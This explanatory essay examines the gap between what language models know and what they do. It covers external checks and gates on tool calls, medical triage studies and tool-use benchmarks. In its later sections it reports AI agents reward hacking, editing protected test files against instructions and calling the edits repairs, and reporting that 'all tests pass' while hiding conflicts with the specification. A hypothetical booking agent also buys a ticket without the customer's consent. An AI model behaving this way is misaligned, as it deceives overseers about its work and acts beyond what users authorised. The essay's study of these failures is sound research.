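# Can external fact-checking close the gap between what a language model knows and what it does?

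## The gap between knowing and acting, and what an external check is

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Once a company connects it to other software, it can also take actions, such as placing an order, editing a file or moving a patient up a queue. The knowledge-action gap is the share of cases in which a model has relevant knowledge but acts against it or without using it. External checks are one type of remedy, ranging from looking up a claim in a document to blocking a change to a database.

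In a hypothetical case, an airline uses a language model as a booking agent, with written instructions to get the customer's confirmation before booking anything. When a tester asks whether a booking needs the customer's confirmation, the model correctly answers that it does. The next day, a customer writes that she has to get from Chicago to Denver on Friday afternoon and is looking for the cheapest seat. The agent finds a basic economy seat for $212, buys it with the card in her profile, and tells her that she has a seat on the 3:40 flight. She had not agreed to the purchase or seen the price, and she did not know that the airline allows no changes to basic economy flights.

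*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its policy for a fictional airline's agent requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before making it. The agent must also check that cancellations and flight changes follow the rules, because the booking software does not.

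The invented agent answered the tester correctly, and its message to the customer was also true. Someone who fact-checked both would find nothing to correct.

### From text to action

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI tells developers that a tool is a piece of functionality the model has been told it can use, such as a flight search or a refund. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, software outside the model carries it out, and the result comes back into the conversation.

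In the Denver booking, the loop starts with the instructions, which contain the airline's policy and descriptions of the tools. The instructions and the customer's message make up the context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. Many models then write some reasoning, working text in which they weigh what to do. Next, the model makes a tool call, requesting a flight search with the origin, destination and date filled in. The airline's software runs the search and adds the result to the context, which grows with every call. On the next pass, the model calls the booking tool. The loop ends when the model produces an output without a tool call, and that output is the report to the customer.

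An action here means an output that changes something or commits to a decision. Of those two calls, only the booking counts, because the search changed nothing. A recommendation to send a patient home would also count, even if no software carries it out, because it commits to a decision.

There is a short interval between the booking call and the booking. During that time, anyone with access to the software can inspect the request, and the customer's card has not yet been charged.

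### Three ways to measure what a model knows

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, who study facts that models hold but don't express, note that the research literature has no clear definition of knowledge for language models. In practice, researchers measure one of three things: whether the model answers correctly when asked, whether it states the fact in its reasoning, or whether the fact can be decoded from its internal activations.

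The simplest way to test whether a model knows something is to ask it. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question. This works on any model, but Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that the answer can vary with the wording of the question and with the procedure that picks the model's words. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies definitions from epistemology to language models, includes a much stricter standard. The proposition must be true, and the model must hold it with high confidence, believe whatever follows from it, and believe nothing that conflicts with it. For example, an agent that meets this standard for the confirmation rule would also say no when a tester asks whether it may book first and ask afterwards.

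Reasoning is better evidence in one respect, since it comes directly before the action and in the same situation. But it isn't always visible. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers cannot see reasoning tokens, the units of text in which the model reasons, through the interface they use. Reasoning is also not a reliable record of what produced the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that reasoning traces need not reflect the computations responsible for the final answer.

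Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to each output. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to read a fact from them. Gekhman and colleagues offer a way to put the result on the same scale as the model's visible behaviour. For a given question they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, score both, and count:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

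Suppose the question is what an extra bag costs. Pairing each of two phrasings of the correct answer ("$50" and "fifty dollars") with each of three wrong amounts gives six pairs. If a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher in five of them, K = 5/6, or about 0.83. The scores can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs or from a probe on its activations. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" when the probe ranks answers better, by a clear margin, than every method based on output probabilities.

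Finding a fact in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, and Okcu and colleagues separate the two. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers the objection that the probe may read one internal pattern while a different, less accurate one drives the action. Okcu and colleagues reply that this would be one way for the gap to arise, since an accurate estimate was accessible and the action did not make use of it. That seems right as a point of definition, but it leaves open what one would have to repair to close the gap.

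The three measures can give different results for the Denver booking. The tester established that the model answers correctly when asked. If the airline's engineers read the model's reasoning and find only a plan to buy the cheapest afternoon seat, with no mention of the rule, then by that measure the knowledge was absent. A probe might still read "customer has not confirmed" from the activations at the moment of the booking call. Alternatively, the reasoning might include the sentence "I should confirm the price with her first", followed directly by the booking. A figure for the knowledge-action gap therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure of knowledge it uses.

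The agent needed to know both that a booking requires the customer's consent and that this customer had not given it. The tester asked only about the rule. The model may have taken "looking for the cheapest seat" as consent, in which case it knew the rule but misunderstood the conversation.

### Checks, references and gates

An external check is a component outside the acting model that compares the model's statement or action with a reference and returns a verdict. The reference may be a set of documents, the state of a database, a written policy, the conversation so far or a computation. The verdict is pass, fail or undecided, with or without an explanation. Having the model review its own work may help, but it is not an external check.

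Retrieval means searching documents or databases outside the model and adding the results to its context. In retrieval-based verification, software searches for documents relevant to a claim and judges whether they support it.

The reference determines which errors a check can find. The agent's report passes a check against the booking database, because the customer does have the seat. But the booking call fails a check against the policy and the conversation, because the agent listed no details and the customer never said yes. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build agents, includes an airline task converted from τ²-Bench. An agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly the state that a reference sequence of actions would have produced, and if the customer has heard every fact that the case requires. A language model also judges whether the agent complied with the policy,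 but that judgement carries zero weight in the score. If the woman in the example would have accepted the $212 seat anyway, an agent that booked it without asking could still get full marks. The score is a defensible measure of whether the job got done, but it doesn't measure whether the agent followed the rule.

A gate is a check that stops any action that fails it. Other checks only advise the model, which may ignore the advice. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a tool that cancels orders. When the model calls this tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and waits for someone to approve or reject it. A rejection need not end the run. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a hook (code that runs at a set point in the agent's loop) can refuse a call before it executes, and the model receives the rejection message in place of a result.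 OpenAI's checks on tool calls can either reject a call with a message or halt the run.

For the Denver booking, a gate would check the conversation for a yes that comes after a list of the flight, price and fare class. If there were none, it would block the booking. The gate has to be at the booking tool because a check on the agent's final message would run after the purchase. OpenAI's guide accordingly recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the check can't reach a verdict. For security work, OpenAI advises that the system "fail closed", meaning block the action, if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

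Two numbers describe how well a check detects errors. Take ten invented bookings, four made without the customer's yes and six made properly:

| | Check fails the booking | Check passes the booking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bookings without a yes | 3 | 1 |
| 6 bookings with a yes | 1 | 5 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the check catches, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct actions that it wrongly flags, here 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Either figure alone can mislead, since a check that flags every booking has perfect recall. Google notes in its developer documentation that a stricter threshold for raising a flag usually produces fewer false alarms but lets more errors through. It also advises against relying on recall when there are only one or two real errors.

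### Missing information and unused information

The Denver booking could also have gone wrong if the airline had forgotten to put the confirmation rule in the instructions. The agent would have booked the same seat, and the customer would have made the same complaint. But in that case the model would have lacked a fact, which a fact-check could supply by retrieving the policy. In the original example, the rule was already in the context and the model could state it on request, so adding it again may not change anything.

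Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, drew this distinction for factually wrong answers. Sometimes the model lacks the correct answer, and sometimes it gives the correct answer under some prompts but a wrong one under similar prompts. They argue that a model that lacks the knowledge should consult an outside source or abstain, while one that has it may be corrected by a different prompt or an intervention in its computation. When a model has to act, it can also fail by not acting on a correct answer.

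Okcu and colleagues express the distinction as an equation. They estimate how probable the agent takes each possible state of the world to be, and infer from its choices how much it values each outcome. They then compare the value that the agent can expect from its action with what it could expect if it knew the true state and chose the best action for it. The shortfall Δ has two parts:

Δ = R + I

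R is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. I is the additional value it could gain over that action if it had perfect information about the state.

In the booking example, with invented numbers, booking is worth 1 if the customer has said yes and 0 if she has not. Asking her is worth 1 if she has not said yes and 0.8 if she has, since a second question is a nuisance. An agent that is 90% sure she has not said yes can expect 0.98 from asking and 0.10 from booking. If it books, the expected shortfall is 0.90, of which R is 0.88 and I is 0.02. Nearly all of the loss comes from information that the agent had and did not use. If the agent is instead 90% sure that she has said yes, booking is worth 0.90 and asking 0.82, so booking is the best choice on those beliefs. The agent makes the same purchase, but R is now 0 and I is 0.10, so only better information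 would have helped.

The equation can miss two kinds of failure. An agent that is completely certain of something false can score zero on both parts, so detecting the error also requires comparing its beliefs with the facts. R also takes the agent's values as given, so an agent that attached no value to the customer's consent could have every fact right, book anyway and show no gap. Okcu and colleagues treat bad preferences as a separate source of failure.

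A model may fail to use information for more than one reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), discussing how models reason about other people's beliefs, proposes three possible explanations for a gap between knowing and doing: the model lacks the capacity, it has the capacity but does not use it spontaneously, or the relevant representations are not connected to its choice of action. If the booking agent just does not apply the rule unprompted, asking it "has the customer said yes?" at the right time could be enough. If the rule is not connected to its choice of action, the agent may answer "no" and still book the seat.

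A check closes the gap to the extent that it leads to more right actions. Suppose, in the ten-booking example, that every customer would agree to the booking if asked. If the check only advises and the agent ignores it, six bookings are right, as before. If the check is a gate and the agent gives up at every refusal, wrong bookings fall from four to one, but right ones also fall from six to five, and four customers leave without a ticket. That may still be worthwhile when a wrong action does serious harm. If the agent instead asks the customer after each refusal and then books, nine bookings are right, and one customer has to confirm twice. The number of right bookings differs across the three cases even though the check's recall is 75% in each.

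## Where knowledge is lost on the way to an action in deployed systems

A fact passes through several steps before it affects what happens. The model has to recall it from its weights (the numbers that training fixed) or find it in the context. The fact then has to influence which option the model chooses, the tool call has to match that choice, and the software has to carry out the call as intended. Afterwards the model reports what it did, and the person reading the report has to use it. The Denver agent went wrong before it wrote the tool call, but a failure at any later step could also have lost the customer her money.

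Some of the evidence on these steps comes from tests of products, including any instructions, search tools and filters the company has added. The rest comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers send their own prompts to the underlying model. Laboratory tests are better at isolating a single step, but a product built on the same model may behave differently.

### Recall from the weights

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so a letter telling patients that one is safer than the other makes no sense. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used requests for such letters in a laboratory test of whether language models apply facts they know. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024, all of which had matched brand and generic drug names almost perfectly in earlier work. For each of 50 drugs, they asked for a persuasive letter that warned of new side effects under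 one name and recommended the same drug under its other name.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote all 50 letters, and Llama3-8B wrote 47. Even Llama3-70B, the most resistant of the five, refused only 21 times.

When Chen and colleagues then told the models they could refuse, GPT-4o turned down 31 of the requests and GPT-4 turned down 32. When they also told the models to recall how the two names relate, both refused 47 times and gave the right reason. Permission to refuse adds no information about drugs, so missing information can't explain why GPT-4o went from no refusals to 31. The further rise to 47 suggests that in some cases the models had learned the fact but didn't recall it without a cue.

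A more charitable reading of the original letters is that the model may have treated the request for persuasive writing as copywriting, where the client is responsible for whether the premise is true. In that case, the knowledge was lost when the model chose to comply, and recall had little to do with it. The letters alone can't show whether this happened. Llama3-8B showed the opposite mismatch. With both cues in the prompt, its refusals without the correct reason rose from one to 33, so its actions improved with no sign that it was using the fact about the drug names.

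Training also helped. After training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and the retrained Llama3-8B complied with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals, though turning down a quarter of valid requests might be unacceptable in a pharmacy.

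An outside observer who sees only the letter can use a list of drug names to catch the error, whether or not the model knew the names were equivalent. To find out whether the model knew, the observer has to ask it separately.

### Use of the context

Much of what an agent needs is in its context, such as a patient's notes, the results of earlier searches, or the confirmation rule that the Denver agent ignored. Pages of flight results may separate such a rule from the decision to buy. Anyone who can read the context can easily check that the rule was there, but can't see whether the model took it into account.

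A false statement in the context can also override what the model learned in training. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a summary of research published in February 2026 by the New York medical school and its collaborators, reports that nine leading models can repeat false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. The researchers analysed more than a million prompts. Repeating a claim shows a knowledge-action gap only if the same model would have rejected it when asked directly. Otherwise, the model lacked the knowledge, and a check against medical literature would supply it.

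Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found smaller slips when they read transcripts of people consulting chatbots about medical scenarios. In two conversations, the model expanded on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another conversation it recommended calling a partial US phone number and also the Australian emergency number. (The participants lived in the UK, though the model may not have known that.)

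### From a stated conclusion to a choice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, an assistant for medical questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety evaluation of it in *Nature Medicine*, testing the product itself on fictional patients. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to determine how urgent each one was. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 exchanges, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

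The tool handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it recommended less urgent care in more than half of the cases that the physicians considered emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. This appears to be a knowledge-action gap within a single message, which an observer can detect just by comparing the explanation with the advice.

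The safety alerts are harder to interpret. Mount Sinai reports that the tool's referrals to a suicide and crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether the model or separate software triggers those referrals, so they can't determine at which step the information was lost.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the headline result depends on how the test was built. The "more than half" that failed were 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). Those answers cover only four cases in 16 versions each, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The prompt also required the tool to pick a letter from A (stay at home)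 to D (go to the emergency department now) using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 reference cases in four formats. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The table's last column covers only the four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
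|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, full original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, also converted the prose answers to letters. For prose answers to the patient-style emergencies, every label less urgent than D was a C, meaning a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, though the advice itself was typically to be seen that day. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, which a real patient could have supplied in a reply.

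Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that, because each format produced fresh answers, they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. They also withdraw a claim from an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation "rescues" triage. Their reply weakens the 51.6% figure more than it weakens the observation about asthma. All six models tended to rate the asthma case without objective data below D in every format, and ChatGPT Health answered C in 15 of 16 versions.

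Doctors disagree about whether the asthma advice was wrong. The patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The benchmark's answer was that the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, but the physician who audited a sample of the answers disagreed. If the auditor is right, the model named the danger and gave defensible advice, so no knowledge was lost. One auditor's opinion is weak evidence against three physicians working from published guidelines, but a check that used the benchmark's answer as its reference would flag advice that some doctors would give.

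Newer models still underestimate the urgency of some respiratory cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers scored 50 answers per model to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised every warning sign in 44 answers but gave an acceptable recommendation in only 42, so at least two answers recognised every sign but gave an unacceptable recommendation. The same was true of at least three answers from each of the other two models. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a far larger gap between knowledge and action when they measured knowledge in a model's activations.

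Programming tasks provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers can often read the agent's reasoning next to its edits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has catalogued cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's author did not intend. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models know the user would not want them to cheat and do so anyway. METR detected the cases by running simple automated monitors over the models' reasoning during its own evaluations. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), METR found reward hacking in under 1% of runs on its general tasks but in over 30% on research engineering tasks.

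Reward hacking is a purer example of unused information than the triage cases if the model knows what the user wants, because no document search would have supplied that more clearly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and collected 681 runs in which two judges agreed that the agent had cheated. A language model then classified what the agents had written. In 291 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In 113, or 17%, it explicitly questioned the strategy's validity. An agent that presents a shortcut as a success may believe that shortcuts are allowed, in which case it lacks information that a clearer instruction could provide. The same data therefore support either a small or a large gap between knowledge and action, depending on which runs count as knowing.

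Rates of reward hacking vary by model and environment. *Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark of 13 models on tool-use tasks, in which the newest Claude models never exploited the environment and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of runs. Hardening the environment cut exploits by 87.7% without changing what the models knew.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an internal signal that precedes cheating. In three models they found a pattern of activations that rises as failures accumulate, and on difficult or impossible coding tasks it rose over the turns before a hack. Subtracting a moderate amount of this pattern reduced cheating in one model, Qwen3.6-27B. Subtracting more caused the agent to read failing tests as passing, which closes the gap between knowledge and action only by removing the knowledge. The signal is also an uncertain warning of cheating,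 since in GPT-OSS-20B it did not separate runs that ended in a hack from runs that failed without cheating.

### The tool call and its execution

The model has to express its decision in the fields of a tool call. The Denver agent might choose the Friday flight but enter Saturday's date. Anyone who intercepts the request can see the date, but needs the conversation to know that it's wrong.

A field with a few permitted values can cause subtler errors. A hospital's booking tool might have an urgency field with four options, like the lettered choices in the triage test. In a separate laboratory experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format, changing only the form of the answer. Every model recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in all 25 prose runs. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency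 care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, and the two Claude models in all 25.

The published triage cases suggest that prose can be a worse guide than a letter answer to what a model has concluded. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, all 12 letter answers to the patient-style message sent the patient to the emergency department. One judge read only 3 of the 12 prose answers as doing so, and the other read only 6. A developer who adds a fixed field to a tool therefore has to test how the field affects the model's decisions. A check at this stage can compare the field with the model's written conclusion, if there is one, and return "undecided" when the conclusion is conditional and the field is not.

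Execution can fail even when the call matches the decision. If an agent in τ²-Bench requests a cancellation that the airline's rules forbid, the booking software carries it out and returns a normal result. This silent failure produces no error message, so an observer has to compare the database with the fare rules to detect it.

Software tests can be similarly misleading. When METR ran an agent on a small set of real programming tasks, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. The tests ran correctly but covered too little of what the reviewers cared about. We can't tell from this result alone whether the agent knew what was missing.

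### The report

After acting, the agent describes what it did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which a supplied test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could satisfy both. Across three models, the agent cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of them (27%).

One agent left out a rule that the specification required in FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, and reported that "all five tests pass." Someone who checked that claim against the test log would find it correct, like the Denver agent's message to its customer. In 18 episodes, Qwen edited the test file despite an explicit instruction not to, and described the edit as a repair.

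To catch the omission, an observer needs the record of edits and the original specification, and must check whether the report mentions everything the user would want to know, which is a stricter requirement than being true. This check is easier to automate for some omissions than for others. A program can detect that an agent has changed a protected file, but it may take a reviewer to decide whether a changed line abandons the specification.

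### Uptake by the person who reads it

Even an accurate and complete report can fail to affect what its reader does. Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses for each group.

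Given the whole scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. Participants using the models chose what to do correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

The transcripts show roughly where the medical knowledge was lost. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, averaged over the three models. So around 26 percentage points were lost between the full scenario and the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer.

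Part of the first loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 participants gave only partial information in their opening message. Seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. But the models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

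The relevant fact was in the conversation, but nothing reliably marked it as the one to act on, so it would be unfair to blame careless readers for the loss between the chat and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

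For decisions about what to do, however, most of the errors came from the models themselves, which chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases when working alone. Accuracy fell by at least another 12 points when members of the public consulted the models. Better conversations could recover those points, but fixing the other errors requires better judgement from the model.

Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, using models that are now several generations old and participants who were not ill. They tested the models in a research interface, so the study doesn't measure any current product. Its most lasting lesson may be that simulated users would have hidden a substantial part of the loss. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases,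 and their scores were unrelated to those of real people on the same scenarios.

In deployment, an observer usually can't see what happens after the conversation ends. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study by Judson and colleagues that followed patients further. Of the patients an AI tool had classed as emergencies, 53% had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. The tools in the review aren't necessarily language models, and a missing visit isn't necessarily a mistake, since the patient may have recovered or gone elsewhere. Following a tool's advice can also cause harm. In another study in the review, 60% of the users whom a tool had directed to unnecessarily urgent care intended to follow its advice. Anyone checking whether patients follow advice therefore has to assess the advice before counting a departure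 from it as a failure.

| Stage | Typical failure | Reference a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from the weights | A model that can match two names for a drug writes a letter calling one safer than the other | A list of drug names, or another source for the fact |
| Use of the context | An agent books a flight without the customer's consent, although the policy requires it | The written policy and the conversation |
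| From stated conclusion to choice | An explanation names signs of respiratory failure and the advice is to wait | The explanation itself and an agreed triage guideline |
| Writing the tool call | A model that recommends emergency care in prose selects a less urgent option in a fixed field | The written conclusion and the user's request |
| Execution | Software carries out a forbidden cancellation and returns a normal result | The state of the database and the fare rules |
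| Report | An agent drops a required rule and reports that all tests pass | The record of edits and the specification |
| Uptake | A chatbot mentions the right condition and the user leaves it out of the decision | The user's decision and an independent judgement of the advice |

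## Testing whether the model knew what it failed to act on

A wrong booking looks the same in the airline's records whether the agent lacked a fact or ignored one. An investigator who can't see inside the model can still tell which happened, but it takes three steps.

The investigator can start by giving the model the same conversation in a new session and asking what the airline's rule is and whether this customer has agreed to this purchase. One reply isn't enough, because answers vary. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a model as able to answer a question without a calculator or a search engine only if it answered correctly in all of ten separate runs. A looser standard credits the model with more knowledge and so tends to produce a larger gap.

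Next, the investigator checks whether what the model wrote before it acted states the relevant fact, ideally without knowing what the model did next. Finally, the investigator works out the best action for someone with exactly the information the model had, and compares the model's action with that. Without this comparison, the investigator may blame the model for a choice that was reasonable at the time.

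### Four cells and three percentages

Suppose the investigator does this for 100 invented decisions by the booking agent, each a choice between booking at once and asking the customer first:

| | Acted rightly | Acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Knew whether the customer had agreed | 60 | 20 |
| Did not know | 5 | 15 |

The knowledge-action gap is the 20 cases in which the agent knew but acted wrongly. That is 20% of all decisions, 25% of the decisions in which the agent knew, and 57% of the wrong ones. Published figures use different denominators, so they are hard to compare.

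The table also shows how many errors fact-finding could prevent. Suppose the airline adds a lookup that always tells the agent whether the customer has agreed. If the agent still acts wrongly a quarter of the time when it knows, it will get 25 of the 100 decisions wrong, down from 35.

### Asking in a separate session

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, filled in the four cells for 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some 310 tasks required outside tools throughout, for example to fetch live data, while 398, such as translating or summarising a text, required none. The rest mixed the two. To measure knowing, they asked the model which tools it would need, without letting it carry out the task. To measure acting, they let the same model work freely and recorded the tools it called.

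Two of the models show how much the result depends on the task. The figures are percentages of tasks:

| Model and tasks | Knew, acted rightly | Knew, acted wrongly | Did not know, acted rightly | Did not know, acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning, tools required | 53.2 | 43.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, tools required | 92.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, no tools required | 6.0 | 23.1 | 14.6 | 56.3 |
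| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, no tools required | 2.8 | 42.0 | 8.3 | 47.0 |

For each row, Li and colleagues subtract the share of cases in which the model acted rightly without knowing from the share in which it knew but acted wrongly. On tasks that required tools, the difference was 42.6 points for Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the version that reasons first. But reasoning first doesn't guarantee such a result. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it acts, and it knew but acted wrongly in 45.5% of the same tasks.

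The first row probably overstates what the model knew. When it had to name the tools it would need, the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 98.7% on tasks that required tools and 8.0% on tasks that required none. It seems to have named tools almost regardless of the task, which looks like knowledge when every task requires tools. A test of the booking agent should therefore include customers who did agree, because otherwise an agent that always answers "she hasn't agreed" will appear to know every case.

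On tasks that required no tools, reasoning increased the share in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it didn't need a tool but called one anyway. Many of these errors did little harm, since the model with reasoning still completed 96.2% of the tasks correctly. An unnecessary call to a translation tool wastes time and money, but that is much less serious than charging a customer for a ticket she never accepted.

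The single difference can also leave out most of what happened. GPT-4o's difference on the mixed tasks was exactly zero, because each of the two mismatched cells held 4.9% of them. In 89.4% of the mixed tasks, the model was wrong about the tools and then used the wrong ones.

Li and colleagues judge whether a task needs a tool by limits they expect all language models to share. Cheng and colleagues argue that the need depends on the model, so they determine it from each model's own ten runs without tools. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily 1,526 times and failed to call it when needed 140 times. Llama-3.2-3B mostly erred the other way, with 600 unnecessary calls and 1,559 missing ones. These counts alone can't show a knowledge-action gap, because they compare need with action and don't measure whether the model recognised the need. Cheng and colleagues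 use probes to estimate that recognition.

### Grading the reasoning before the action

Reasoning is easiest to grade when the right answer is a number. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a bandit task, in which a model chooses among coloured buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own unknown average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. A standard method, the upper confidence bound, gives each button a score:

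score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the model presses the button more often. An untried button has an infinite score, so the method tries every button before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them in 64 games. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave its highest score to the button that really had the highest score, even if it made small arithmetic errors. They called an action optimal if the model pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

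The model's reasoning was correct in 87% of decisions (an appendix says 89%). Within that group, the reported figures are 58% for the greedy action and 21% for the optimal one. Schmied and colleagues describe these as shares of the decisions with correct reasoning, but they also say that the percentages for correct reasoning add up to 87%, which suggests they are shares of all decisions. In that case, the model acted optimally in about 24% of the decisions with correct reasoning. On either reading, it usually worked out the right scores but did not press the optimal button.

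One published response makes it less clear that the model knew what to do. The model gives the untried buttons an infinite score and adds a note about exploring them later, but then writes that green has the highest score, at 1.47, and presses green. This would count as knowledge the model failed to act on if a grader checked the scores, but as a reasoning mistake followed by a matching action if the grader checked the conclusion.

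By definition, a greedy press can be wrong only while some button remains untried, so every greedy error was a failure to try something new. When Schmied and colleagues made Gemma 2 27B try every button once at the start, it came close to the standard method's results. These forced presses also gave the model rewards it would not have collected by itself, so the improvement came partly from better information. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a more general remedy for models that write a correct algorithm but fail to follow it, which is to have ordinary software run the algorithm.

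Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that actions with higher rewards become more likely, also helped. Schmied and colleagues trained smaller versions of Gemma 2 on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed. After training, the 2B and 9B versions both came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B version tried also rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for untried buttons during training raised the share tried from 50% to 70%.

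Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. However, they compared reasoning with action in the 27B version before training, while the results just described come from the smaller versions. More exploration is consistent with a narrower gap, but also with a better grasp of the method.

Grading is harder when the reasoning is about a patient. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most of them from US treatment guidelines and the rest from published cases. A fixed program scored the answers and flagged those in which the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final decision was not fully correct. The share of items flagged ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

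These figures may overstate what the model knew. The pattern often appeared when the guideline allowed two or three treatments. In those cases, the model listed the right one among others, then asked for more information instead of choosing. Listing the right treatment doesn't show that the model knew which one suited the patient.

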